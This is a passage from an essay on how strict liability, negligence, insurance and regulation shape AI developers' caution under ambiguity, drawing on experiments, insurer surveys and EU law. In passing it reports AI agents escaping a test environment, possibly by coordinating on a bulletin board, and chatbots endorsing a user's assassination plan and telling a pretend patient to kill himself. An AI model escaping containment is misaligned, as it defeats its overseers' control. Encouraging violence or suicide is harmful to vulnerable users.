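Pannequin and Ropaul, in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, compared strict liability and negligence in a laboratory near Paris in 2015. They analysed 24 decisions from each of 122 people. In every round, a participant held tokens worth 10 euros and ran an activity that might damage the environment. An accident could cost all 10 euros, and the participant could spend up to 1 euro to reduce the damage. Spending 40 cents minimised the combined cost of precautions and expected damage.

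In strict liability rounds, participants paid for any damage. In negligence rounds, they paid nothing if they had spent at least 40 cents, which the instructions called a "critical value" without mentioning the law. Sometimes they knew that the chance of an accident was 10%. At other times, the computer drew a ball from an urn of ten, two of which could each be blue or black. The participant picked one of these colours, and an accident happened if the computer drew a ball of that colour, so the chance was 0, 10 or 20%.

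| Share of choices above the efficient 40 cents | Known probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | 51% | 69% |
| Strict liability, insurance available | 28% | 29% |
| Negligence, no insurance | 4% | 4% |
| Negligence, insurance available | 2% | 4% |

More than half the choices were exactly 40 cents in every version of negligence, and fewer than half were in every version of strict liability. The theory that liability drops sharply at the due care standard predicts this difference. The rise from 51% to 69% also fits the result that ambiguity aversion increases spending on limiting a loss.

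But ambiguity aversion probably didn't cause that rise. In a separate test, only 8% of the participants were averse to ambiguity, while 43% liked it and the rest were neutral. In theory, those who liked it would spend too little under strict liability, yet without insurance they mostly spent too much. People in the experiment by Lampach and colleagues also invested more when the probability was ambiguous, however optimistic they were. Not knowing the odds seems to make people spend more on simple precautions, for a reason that the standard tests of attitudes to ambiguity don't measure.

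When participants could buy insurance at a fair price, ambiguity hardly changed how many overspent on precautions, because many bought insurance instead. An AI developer whose insurer excludes AI is more like the participants who had no insurance.

The experiment also made the negligence rule easy to follow. Pannequin and Ropaul set the critical value at the efficient level and told everyone what it was, whereas under strict liability participants had to find the best of ten options in a table. Of the choices made by risk-averse participants with known odds and no insurance, 88% were efficient under negligence and 5% under strict liability. People can evidently follow a standard that is clear and correct, but for a novel failure mode somebody would first have to work out what the standard should be.

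### What insurers charge for not knowing

Insurers have more practice with probabilities than students do, and in surveys they charge a good deal more when a probability is ambiguous. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known survey. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, priced a policy for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals. There was a 1% chance of a leak, which would cost $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000.

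In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), insurers' average answer corresponded to a premium of $17,500 when experts agreed that the probability of a loss was 1%, and $27,000, or 54% more, when experts disagreed widely around that figure. When the size of the loss was also uncertain, the premium was $32,300. For earthquake damage to a factory, ambiguity about the probability added only 19% to the premium.

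Actuaries, who calculate what an insurance policy should cost, reacted even more strongly in some cases. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked them to price a warranty on a computer component that costs $100 to repair. The manufacturer had sold 100,000 units. In the version below, either all the components would fail or none would. The prices are calculated from the median answers that Kunreuther and colleagues report.

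| Chance of failure | Fair price | Price if the chance is known | Price if it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

This version, in which all the components fail together, is the most informative because it rules out risk aversion as the reason for charging more when the probability is uncertain. If the components failed independently, a wrong estimate would still affect all 100,000 warranties, so an insurer that disliked only risk would have a reason to charge more. When they all fail together, the insurer faces a single bet, and an insurer that averaged its estimates would charge the same in both columns. However, only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, and no money was at stake.

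Some of the actuaries wrote down their reasoning, which was usually a rule of thumb. One multiplied the expected loss by 100/70 when the probability was ambiguous. Another used a "Conf factor" of 1.25. These rules look more like professional habits than signs of a personal dislike of ambiguity.

Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, also quoted higher prices, although only 9% of those contacted replied. In follow-up interviews, they said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. But if they suspected they didn't know something important, they tended to refuse at any price, because the customer might know it. An insurer considering a developer's newest model is often in that last situation, which may help explain why insurers have excluded AI instead of charging more for it.

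### Aversion or a different estimate?

Insurers who charge more when a probability is uncertain aren't necessarily averse to ambiguity. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. In one version, two modelling firms agreed that the chance of a $100,000 claim was 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the first version, average one-year premiums were 25% higher when both firms gave the range and 30% higher when they disagreed. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so using the midpoint would by itself raise the expected claim by 25%.

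However, the ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that was neutral to ambiguity and averaged the estimates would have raised its premium by about 25%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. Ambiguity aversion probably still explains some of the increase, since median premiums rose by at least 50%. But only 41 of the 80 professionals charged more under both kinds of ambiguity than when the firms agreed on 1%.

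The older surveys have a similar weakness. A best estimate of 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by much more, so an actuary who hears that experts disagree widely may reasonably conclude that the chance is above 1%. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of ambiguous risk information*, found that people do revise their beliefs in this way. Their 646 participants judged environmental dangers to be greater when the information about them was more ambiguous. Participants also judged the dangers to be greater when the worst evidence came last, even when the order carried no information.

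Because of solvency rules, ambiguity can also raise prices when nobody at the insurer dislikes it. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, model an insurer that only wants profit, but whose managers or regulator require it to hold enough capital to survive under every credible estimate. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example, with 1,000 policies that each pay $25 million, must be 99.5% sure of surviving. If the chance of a claim is known to be 20%, it needs about $0.8 billion beyond the claims it expects. If the chance could be either 10% or 30%, and is the same for every policy, it needs about $3.4 billion. If that capital costs 10% a year, the ambiguity raises the price of a policy from about $5.1 million to $5.3 million.

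### Fear of small chances, hope about large ones

In a survey published in 1999, Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson asked 266 business owners and managers to compare known and ambiguous chances of storm damage within a decade. Most preferred the known chance when damage was unlikely and the ambiguous chance when it was likely. They called the first reaction fear and the second hope, and estimated that preferences switched at a probability of about one half.

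The reversal makes intuitive sense. When the experts' average is 5%, their disagreement mainly suggests that the risk could be much higher, whereas at 90% it suggests that the loss may not happen after all. The actuaries' prices fit this explanation, since ambiguity multiplied them by ten at the lowest probability and by two at the highest.

The neo-additive model can produce this reversal because it raises only probabilities below the person's pessimism, but maxmin and the smooth model with an ambiguity-averse φ can't. Viscusi and Chesson's result corresponds to pessimism of 0.5. A person with that pessimism and a lack of confidence of 0.2 treats a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%.

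A developer like this reacts too little to changes in probability, as Teitelbaum's injurer does when the size of the harm is fixed. Precautions against such harm may depend more on how sharply people distinguish between probabilities than on whether they dislike ambiguity.

In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) measured both tendencies in a broad sample of the Dutch population, using six rounds of choices about financial markets and climate change with real money at stake. They sorted people into four groups of roughly similar size. One group behaved almost as if it used ordinary probabilities. Two groups distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events; one of these was averse to ambiguity and the other sought it. The fourth group chose too erratically to classify. People's attitudes were fairly stable over time, but they varied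 too much from person to person for a court or regulator to assume a typical one.

Another large experiment found even less aversion. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, gave more than 500 participants 20 euros each and had them choose between bags of coloured chips with known and unknown contents. Some could lose all 20 euros, with a chance of either 50% or 10%. Based on earlier studies, Kocher and colleagues expected aversion when the chance of loss was 10%, but they found clear aversion only in Ellsberg's original case, an even chance of winning money. In the other cases, participants were neutral or preferred the unknown bag. In an earlier draft, they excluded the neutral participants, who were the majority, and found the familiar pattern of fear and hope among the rest.

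A 10% chance of losing 20 euros is very different from a rare catastrophe. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* comes closer, because it used large sums and very small probabilities. It found that many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing and the others would pay more. If developers are similar, ambiguity may lead some of them to take a remote danger seriously for the first time, which is different from making an already worried developer slightly more careful.

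It is unclear how well any of these measurements predict behaviour outside the laboratory. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, describes the evidence as mixed.

### Founders and committees

In 2016, Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag compared attitudes to risk and ambiguity among about 2,300 Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others did. In games for real money, they were less averse to losses but no less averse to risk or ambiguity.

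In a 2013 study, Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 Chinese chief executives with ordinary people and found no difference in their attitudes to ambiguity. But the executives were more willing to take chances that depended on other people, by competing with them or trusting them. If AI founders are similar, they might be as wary of an unknown danger as anyone else but unusually willing to enter a race.

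Founders may also hold different beliefs. In a 1988 survey of almost 3,000 new business owners, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. But the survey measured optimism about business, and a founder who is confident that a product will sell may still fear that it will cause harm.

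Large decisions at AI companies usually involve several people, but there is little evidence on how groups handle ambiguity. In a 2007 experiment by Robin Keller, Rakesh Sarin and Jayavel Sounderpandian, pairs who priced bets together were still averse to ambiguity. In a 2013 experiment by Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin, discussion moved people towards ambiguity neutrality when they stood to gain by persuading each other. A committee that argues seriously might therefore rely more on a simple average of the probability estimates than its members did at the start.

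There is better evidence that people avoid ambiguity when others are watching. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams in which people were more averse to ambiguity if they knew others would scrutinise their choice. In 2008 Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker had people play Ellsberg's game for one of two films on DVD. When nobody else knew which film a player wanted, and so nobody else could tell whether the player had lost, the aversion disappeared.

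People may avoid unknown odds partly because a bad result would make them look foolish. Inside a company, fear of blame can make managers more or less cautious. A manager who expects blame for an accident will want more tests, but one who expects blame for losing the market to a rival may see delay as the greater risk.

### Do uncertain penalties deter?

If people fear unknown penalties, vague enforcement could make them more careful at no extra cost. Tom Baker, Alon Harel and Tamar Kugler found some support for this in experiments reported in 2004. Uncertainty about either the size or the chance of a penalty increased deterrence, even though the expected penalty stayed the same. In a 2012 study by Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness, participants in a speeding game also committed fewer violations when they didn't know which enforcement regime they faced.

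Tax experiments are less encouraging. James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee found in 1992 that uncertainty about tax rates, audits and penalties increased compliance when participants received nothing in return for their taxes. When the taxes funded something that benefited the group, uncertainty generally reduced compliance.

Ambiguity sometimes raises compliance, but regulators would be unwise to rely on it. Participants in these games knew exactly what counted as a violation, while a developer facing a vague standard of care does not. The pattern of fear and hope also suggests that ambiguity may encourage a firm that thinks a penalty is likely, by giving it hope of avoiding one. Finally, vague enforcement doesn't show developers which precautions work.

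### What carries over to an AI company

Insurers' behaviour is the most predictable. They will probably charge more for ambiguous AI risks or refuse to cover them, whether because of ambiguity aversion, cautious estimates or capital rules. The case for assuming that developers are ambiguity-averse is much weaker.

The stakes are also far larger than in any experiment. Pannequin and Ropaul's participants risked their own 10 euros, whereas the people who decide to release a model may become rich if it succeeds, while strangers bear most of the harm if it fails. In 2016 Christian König-Kersting and Trautmann found that people who chose on behalf of others had the same attitudes to ambiguity as people who chose for themselves. But their experiment concerned possible gains, and the people who chose for others did not stand to get rich at the others' expense.

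People also choose whether to work at AI companies. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably cause a disaster may refuse to work on it, or may join a company to make it safer and leave if that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four senior staff put the chance of serious harm at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If the person who said 50% resigns, the average falls from about 21% to 12%, and the worst estimate falls from 50% to 20%. The company would then be less cautious whether it used the average or the worst estimate (maxmin), although nobody's attitude had changed and nobody had learned anything about the model.

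This kind of selection makes optimistic beliefs a bigger concern than attitudes to ambiguity, because ambiguity aversion has no effect on a firm that is sure its model is safe.

### Why conduct does not reveal the motive

Suppose an outsider sees a strictly liable developer in the running example spend $4.5 million on care instead of the efficient $4 million. Each of the following developers would spend that amount.

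| Why the developer spends 4.5 | Most it would pay to insure against liability |
|---|---|
| It holds set A and is averse to ambiguity (smooth model, k = 0.2) | 5.0 |
| It has one estimate, 21% higher than 1/(1 + c), and is averse to nothing | 5.5 |
| It knows the probability is 1/(1 + c) but is averse to risk | 5.9 |
| It knows the probability and expects an accident to cost it another 5.25 in lost customers | 4.5 |

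The law would treat these developers differently if courts could tell them apart. The second might be right about the danger. The fourth takes more care because customers would punish it for an accident, and a court would have no reason to correct that extra care. Only the first would cut its spending to 4 if it learned that the true probability was the average of its two estimates.

Offers of insurance could help to distinguish these motives, because insurance pays damages but doesn't bring back customers. Even so, a developer could have several motives at once, like Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo's managers, and many combinations would lead to the same level of care and the same price. This approach is also hard to use for AI in practice, because few insurers are making such offers.

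Experimenters isolate the effect of ambiguity by having the same person decide twice, once with a known probability and once without, while everything else stays the same. No AI developer has released the same model under both conditions. When one adds safeguards against biological weapons because it can't rule out the danger, we can't compare that decision with the one it would have made had it known the probability.

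A company's conduct may not reflect anyone's attitude to ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues note that bankruptcy does lasting damage to a manager's career, and that managers can't spread this risk as shareholders can. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to their paper, emphasises how the organisation and its institutions influence managers' risk-taking. At an AI company, a cautious release might be due to the manager's bonus, a promise to investors or a contract with a customer.

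Internal documents could show what a developer's staff believed about the danger, which is the most useful thing to know. If the developer recorded its estimates of the danger before each release, and what it expected each precaution to achieve, an investigator could at least separate its beliefs from its motives. But staff who expect a court to read their forecasts have a reason to make them reassuring.

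## Can liability reach failures that nobody foresaw?

A developer can record an estimate only for a failure it has thought of. The maxmin and smooth models have the same limit, because both start from a list of possible outcomes. An outcome missing from every estimate gets no weight, no matter how averse to ambiguity the developer is. A very cautious refrigerant maker in 1930 would have tested its gases for flammability and toxicity but spent nothing to protect the ozone layer.

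The neo-additive model does slightly better because it adds weight to the worst outcome without specifying how that outcome comes about. A pessimist might therefore pay for backups that would limit the damage from almost any accident. But a developer can't use the model to work out how to prevent an accident that nobody has imagined.

Strict liability can still compensate the victims of an accident that nobody foresaw, if the developer has the money. Whether it can also make developers more careful depends on what they learn from the first accident and whether they have a reason to look for dangers before it happens.

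### Adding a possibility to the list

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024) argue in *Tort Liability and Unawareness* that negligence has an important advantage when people start out unaware of a danger. People may be unaware of an activity, such as modern fracking before the 1990s, or of a kind of harm, such as AIDS before 1981. They may also know of both an activity and a harm without suspecting that one causes the other, as with American football and the brain disease CTE.

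To describe what people believe after such a discovery, they use reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person drops the possibilities that new evidence excludes and keeps the relative odds of the rest. Under reverse Bayesianism, the person adds new possibilities and keeps the relative odds of the old ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a company sells an agent with a 20% chance of causing harm and a chatbot that everyone considers harmless. The chatbot then injures someone in a way nobody had thought possible, and the lawsuit establishes that the chance of this was 10%.

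| Chatbot | Agent | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | 80% | 72% |
| No harm | Harm | 20% | 18% |
| Harm | No harm | 0 | 8% |
| Harm | Harm | 0 | 2% |

The first two possibilities each lose a tenth of their probability, so the odds between them remain four to one. The agent's total chance of causing harm is still 20%.

The rule determines how the old probabilities shrink but not how large the new one should be. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the parties learn the new probability, 10%, from the lawsuit. They also assume that the two products fail independently, which is why the 10% splits into 8% and 2%. In a related paper, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021), Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum note that this assumption suits some pairs of activities better than others. Fracking may pollute groundwater whether or not imported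 gas catches fire, but the risks of catching HIV from needles and from sex both depend on how many people have the virus.

Two AI products built on the same underlying model are more like the second pair. Without independence, the chance that both cause harm could be from 0 to 10%, so the agent's chance of causing harm could be from 18% to 28%. Discovering an unforeseen failure in the chatbot makes a known risk in the agent ambiguous, and a maxmin developer would now plan for 28%.

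### A standard that other companies can read

After the first accident, a court applying negligence has to decide how much care is enough. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that other companies can learn from its decision. In the running example, suppose the court finds that the probability of the newly discovered harm is 0.5/(1 + c) and sets the due care standard at 2.54. Another company that knows the size of the harm and how well precautions work can calculate that (1 + 2.54)²/25 is about 0.5, and so infer that the probability is 0.5/(1 + c). If its own product could do four times as much harm, it would know to spend 6.07 on precautions.

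Under strict liability, the court only orders the first company to pay 25. Other companies learn that the danger exists but not how likely it is, so each would have to research the probability itself. An earlier draft, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), compares negligence to the patent system, which is also costly but makes knowledge public. This would help explain why negligence dominates in Britain and America even though it is the more expensive rule to run. The draft doesn't claim that negligence is better in all circumstances.

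The mechanism needs courts to be more precise than they usually are. If a jury decides that a company spending 2 was negligent, others learn only that the standard is above 2, so the danger is at least 36% of 1/(1 + c). The difference between the rules may also be smaller than the model implies. According to the 2019 draft, the probability of harm can matter in strict liability cases too, for instance when the parties dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. A judge who heard evidence about that probability could publish it without setting a standard.

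Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that negligence trials are also valuable because they warn customers and other outsiders about risky companies. Customers who then take their business elsewhere reduce risky activity. This would partly offset the weakness of negligence described earlier, that it gives a careful developer too much reason to release.

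### When the lesson comes late or never

The 2019 draft illustrates its argument with six lawsuits, and says that each led to more awareness and precaution. But a ruling can come long after the injury. In one of the cases, a woman caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1983, and the final verdict came in 1992, seven years after American blood banks began testing donated blood for the virus.

That case is also the only one of the six for which the draft reports a final verdict. Vietnam veterans sued the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange in 1979 and settled for $180 million. Retired football players sued the National Football League in 2011 and settled for about $1 billion. A fracking case reached a verdict, but the judge ordered a new trial and the parties settled before it began. Seven months before the Agent Orange settlement, Dow Chemical, one of the defendants, gave up the ingredient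 that made the herbicide toxic. The league announced new rules on concussion seven months before it settled.

Companies sometimes respond to a lawsuit before any court has set a standard. This is good evidence that lawsuits spread awareness of a danger, but lawsuits would do that under strict liability too. It is weak evidence for negligence's advantage over strict liability, which comes from the standard that courts set.

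An AI developer that replaces its models several times a year would have retired the model at issue long before a verdict that came nine years after the injury. The standard would still matter if later models could fail in the same way. News of a failure reaches other developers sooner than a verdict does. For example, they did not need a court ruling to learn that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July 2026.

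A confidential settlement can hide even the fact that a failure occurred. A developer that expects ten similar claims of $25 million each has a strong reason to pay the first victim much more than $25 million if that stops the other nine from learning what went wrong. A duty to report incidents would make such a settlement less useful to the developer.

The argument also assumes that society can survive the first accident and that the developer can pay for it. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the injurer can pay any damages. If the first accident is a pandemic, a court can't usefully tell other developers how much care they should have taken. For that kind of failure, liability has to change what developers do before anything goes wrong.

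### Rewarding the search for unknown dangers

Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott argue that liability for unknown risks cannot improve care, because nobody can base precautions on a danger they don't know about. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, reply that it can still lead companies to do more research, which Schäfer and Ott accept. Manufacturers are usually the first to see hints that a product is dangerous, and having to pay for dangers they missed gives them a reason to follow up those hints.

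This requires a developer to suspect that its list of dangers is incomplete. The 2019 draft assumes that people don't suspect this, but acknowledges that it may be more realistic to assume they do. That is certainly more realistic for AI companies, which hire people to look for failures nobody has thought of.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden failure mode. If the failure mode exists and the developer doesn't find it, the model will certainly cause harm of 25, because the developer won't know which precautions to take. A search always finds the failure mode if there is one, and the developer can then spend 4 on care to reduce the expected harm to 5, as in the running example. The table leaves out the cost of the search.

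| Rule | Developer's expected cost without a search | Expected cost with a search | What the search is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Negligence, where failing to search is itself negligent | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The search is worth 3.2 to society, so strict liability gives the developer the right incentive. If courts judge developers by what they knew, the developer is better off not searching, just as it could be better off not testing. Treating the failure to search as negligence corrects this. It also makes the search worth more to the developer than to society, because a developer that finds the danger and takes due care no longer pays for the harm that remains. But the court must then decide which searches were worth making for a danger that nobody had described.

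Strict liability avoids that difficulty by relying on the developer's 20% estimate, which is a guess about failures it has not imagined. A developer that puts the chance at zero gains nothing from the search under any of the three rules. Liability for unforeseen failures therefore has the least effect on the most confident developers.

Liability can also deter cautious companies. Faure and colleagues recall that manufacturers would sell a swine flu vaccine only after the US government agreed to be the sole defendant in any claims about side effects. They also cite the lawyer Peter Huber's argument that a company may keep selling an older, more dangerous product because it at least knows what that product's accidents will cost. An AI developer could similarly keep an old model in service when a new one would probably be safer.

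Faure and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every unknown risk. They recommend caution about imposing liability for products with large social benefits, and say that courts should expect more knowledge from companies that can acquire it cheaply. The second recommendation fits AI developers well because, unlike a vaccine maker working with patients, they can test a model in millions of conversations before release and use other models to search the results for failures.

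### Dangers that appear only in use

The case for strict liability weakens if laboratory testing would not reveal the danger. In *Learning by Negligence*, Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) study a technology whose risks become clear only once enough people have used it. They cite a finding that more than half of approved drugs turn out to have serious side effects that the trials missed.

To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose many companies could each gain 5 a year from a new technology. There is a 50% chance that it is harmless, and otherwise the probability of harm is 1/(1 + c), where c is the amount a company spends on care. A strictly liable company would spend 2.54 on care and expect to pay 3.54 in damages, so it would lose about 1.07 and stay out. But if enough companies took part in the first year, everyone would find out whether the technology was harmless. If it was,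 each company would gain 5 in the second year without any precautions, an expected benefit of 2.5. Society would gain from the experiment because this exceeds the first-year loss, but no company wants to go first when it could get the same information by watching the others.

Under negligence with a standard of 2.54, each company expects to gain 2.46 in the first year, so it takes part. Goeschl and Pfrommer find that a well-designed negligence rule can be better than strict liability at this stage. The planner in their model sets the standard partly to keep out users who would gain little, and returns to strict liability once the evidence is available. When the technology would be worth using even without the extra information, strict liability is better from the start.

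A large AI developer may not need this help. If it runs the whole experiment itself and keeps the later profits, the 2.5 outweighs the 1.07 and it will release under strict liability too. A negligence rule also leaves the victims to bear the losses from the experiment, which is hard to defend if the harm may be severe and they receive none of the benefit.

### Foreseeability in American courts

In the United States, a careless defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. The best-known case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a plain package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to her.

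A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact sequence of events. In 1959 a badly moored ship broke loose in Buffalo, hit a second ship and drifted with it into a drawbridge that its operators had failed to raise. The wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded the land upstream. In 1964 a federal appeals court held those at fault liable, although nobody would have predicted the flood. It reasoned that a drifting ship is dangerous in obvious ways and that the damage was of the same general sort as the harm one would expect.

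Strict liability makes less difference here than its name implies. According to the 2019 draft, American law now limits it to a few kinds of accident, including those caused by abnormally dangerous activities and products with manufacturing faults. Courts mostly judge a product's design and warnings by negligence, and an unexpected behaviour in an AI model looks more like a design problem than a manufacturing fault. New Jersey's supreme court went further in 1982 and refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger, but two years later it limited that ruling to the facts of the case.

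*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general rules of this kind can govern AI as they governed earlier inventions, and that laws written for one technology tend to be brittle. Foreseeability supports this view to some extent, since judges can apply it to a failure that no legislature has heard of, but only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

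European product liability is strict, but since 1985 a manufacturer has been able to escape it by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what was usual in the industry. A developer could not use the defence just because its competitors had also missed the problem.

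Countries could opt out of the defence. Faure and colleagues report that Finland and Luxembourg removed it altogether, Spain removed it for food and medicines, and France removed it for products derived from the human body.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the 1985 rules, keeps the defence but adapts it to software. The defence now depends on what could be discovered both when the product was sold and while it remained under the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own computers would therefore probably lose the defence once a failure had come to light, even if nobody could have discovered it at release. Countries may keep their existing exceptions. They may also remove the defence for further categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest, but they must notify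 the European Commission and wait up to six months. A government could try to use this option for AI.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover harm to people, not companies, from products first sold or put into use after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. A model already on sale stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes the model substantially. A model that causes harm during internal testing may fall outside both sets of rules, because it is not yet on the market.

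A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a developer's fault had caused their harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were split over the idea in October. One Green member drew a comparison with a known hazard, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Because the 2022 proposal relied on fault, it would have done little for the victims of a failure that no reasonable developer could have foreseen.

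### A known kind of failure in an unknown form

Many AI failures follow a familiar pattern even when their details are new. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who confided in a companion he had created with the chatbot app Replika. In December 2021 he told it he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later assured him that he could do it. On Christmas Day, police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. (Krook places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.) The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on whether Replika was liable.

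Nobody at the company could have predicted a man with a crossbow at Windsor, but chatbots were already known to endorse terrible plans. In October 2020 the French company Nabla tested the language model GPT-3 as a medical assistant, and when a pretend patient asked whether he should kill himself, it answered that he should. An American court that followed the reasoning of the Buffalo case could well find it foreseeable that a user encouraged by a chatbot would commit violence. The European defence would probably fail too, because anyone could have discovered the chatbot's tendency to agree by typing a few messages.

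Whether negligence liability can reach a failure that nobody foresaw depends on how broadly a court describes the failure. Almost no failure is foreseeable if courts describe each one as narrowly as "a chatbot encourages an assassin". But if the description is as broad as "an AI system does something harmful", every harmful failure is foreseeable, and negligence effectively becomes strict liability.

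A better test is whether a precaution already justified by the known class of failure would have prevented the new instance. Training a companion chatbot not to praise plans for violence would have been worthwhile because of the ordinary threats and suicidal messages it was bound to receive, and it would have worked whoever the target was. Chail's case therefore counts as foreseeable. The escape of OpenAI's agents is harder to classify. Researchers had long expected models to break out of test environments, so stronger containment was an obvious precaution. But if the agents could have escaped only by coordinating on their bulletin board, and no reasonable precaution against a single agent would have stopped them, the company could not have worked out what to do from knowing the class of failure.

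Where no such precaution existed, negligence law excuses the developer and the victims bear the loss. Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot be responsible for machine behaviour they can neither foresee nor control. Society must therefore, he concluded, either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Strict liability offers a third option, at least for compensation, because the developer pays without anyone having to show that it could have foreseen the harm. A company that uses explosives likewise pays for the damage even when it has done nothing wrong.

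## When should regulation supplement or replace liability?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for a failure that nobody foresaw, but only after someone has been hurt and only up to what the developer owns. A regulator can act earlier by requiring tests or safeguards before release. But it has to decide how much to require, and it may know no more about the danger of a new kind of failure than the developer or a court does.

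### Safety rules alongside liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first factor favours liability, because a developer usually knows its own model best. The second and third can favour regulation, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the victim of an AI-written scam may never find out which model wrote it, so they may not know whom to sue.

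The two approaches can also work together. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms and must set one standard for all of them. As an invented example, suppose that half of all developers could cause $9 million of harm and the other half $49 million. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + c), with c in millions of dollars, as in the running example, and victims sue after only 64% of accidents.

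| Policy | Care, less dangerous developers | Care, more dangerous developers | Average of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient care | 2 | 6 | 9.00 |
| Liability alone | 1.4 | 4.6 | 9.25 |
| One safety standard alone | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.77 |
| Standard of 2, plus liability | 2 | 4.6 | 9.18 |

A standard used without liability has to be set for the average developer, so it is too strict for the less dangerous developers and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. If developers are also liable for harm, the regulator can lower the standard, because the more dangerous developers will exceed it to reduce their liability. Shavell's main result is that the best standard is usually lower when firms are also liable.

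Liability can also be too weak to help. If every victim sued but developers had only 16 to lose, the more dangerous ones would spend 3, and the average cost under liability alone would be 10.1. The single standard of 4.4 would then do better, and adding liability to it would change nothing, because no developer would spend more than the standard required. Chen et al. similarly find that liability for AI products cannot produce full efficiency when research could be aimed at reducing extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

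A few proposals would replace part of liability instead. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies overseen by government certify developers that volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the example above, removing liability while keeping the standard at 2 would raise the average cost to 11.7, because the more dangerous developers would also reduce their precaution to 2. Certification therefore needs a stricter standard when it replaces liability than when it supplements it.

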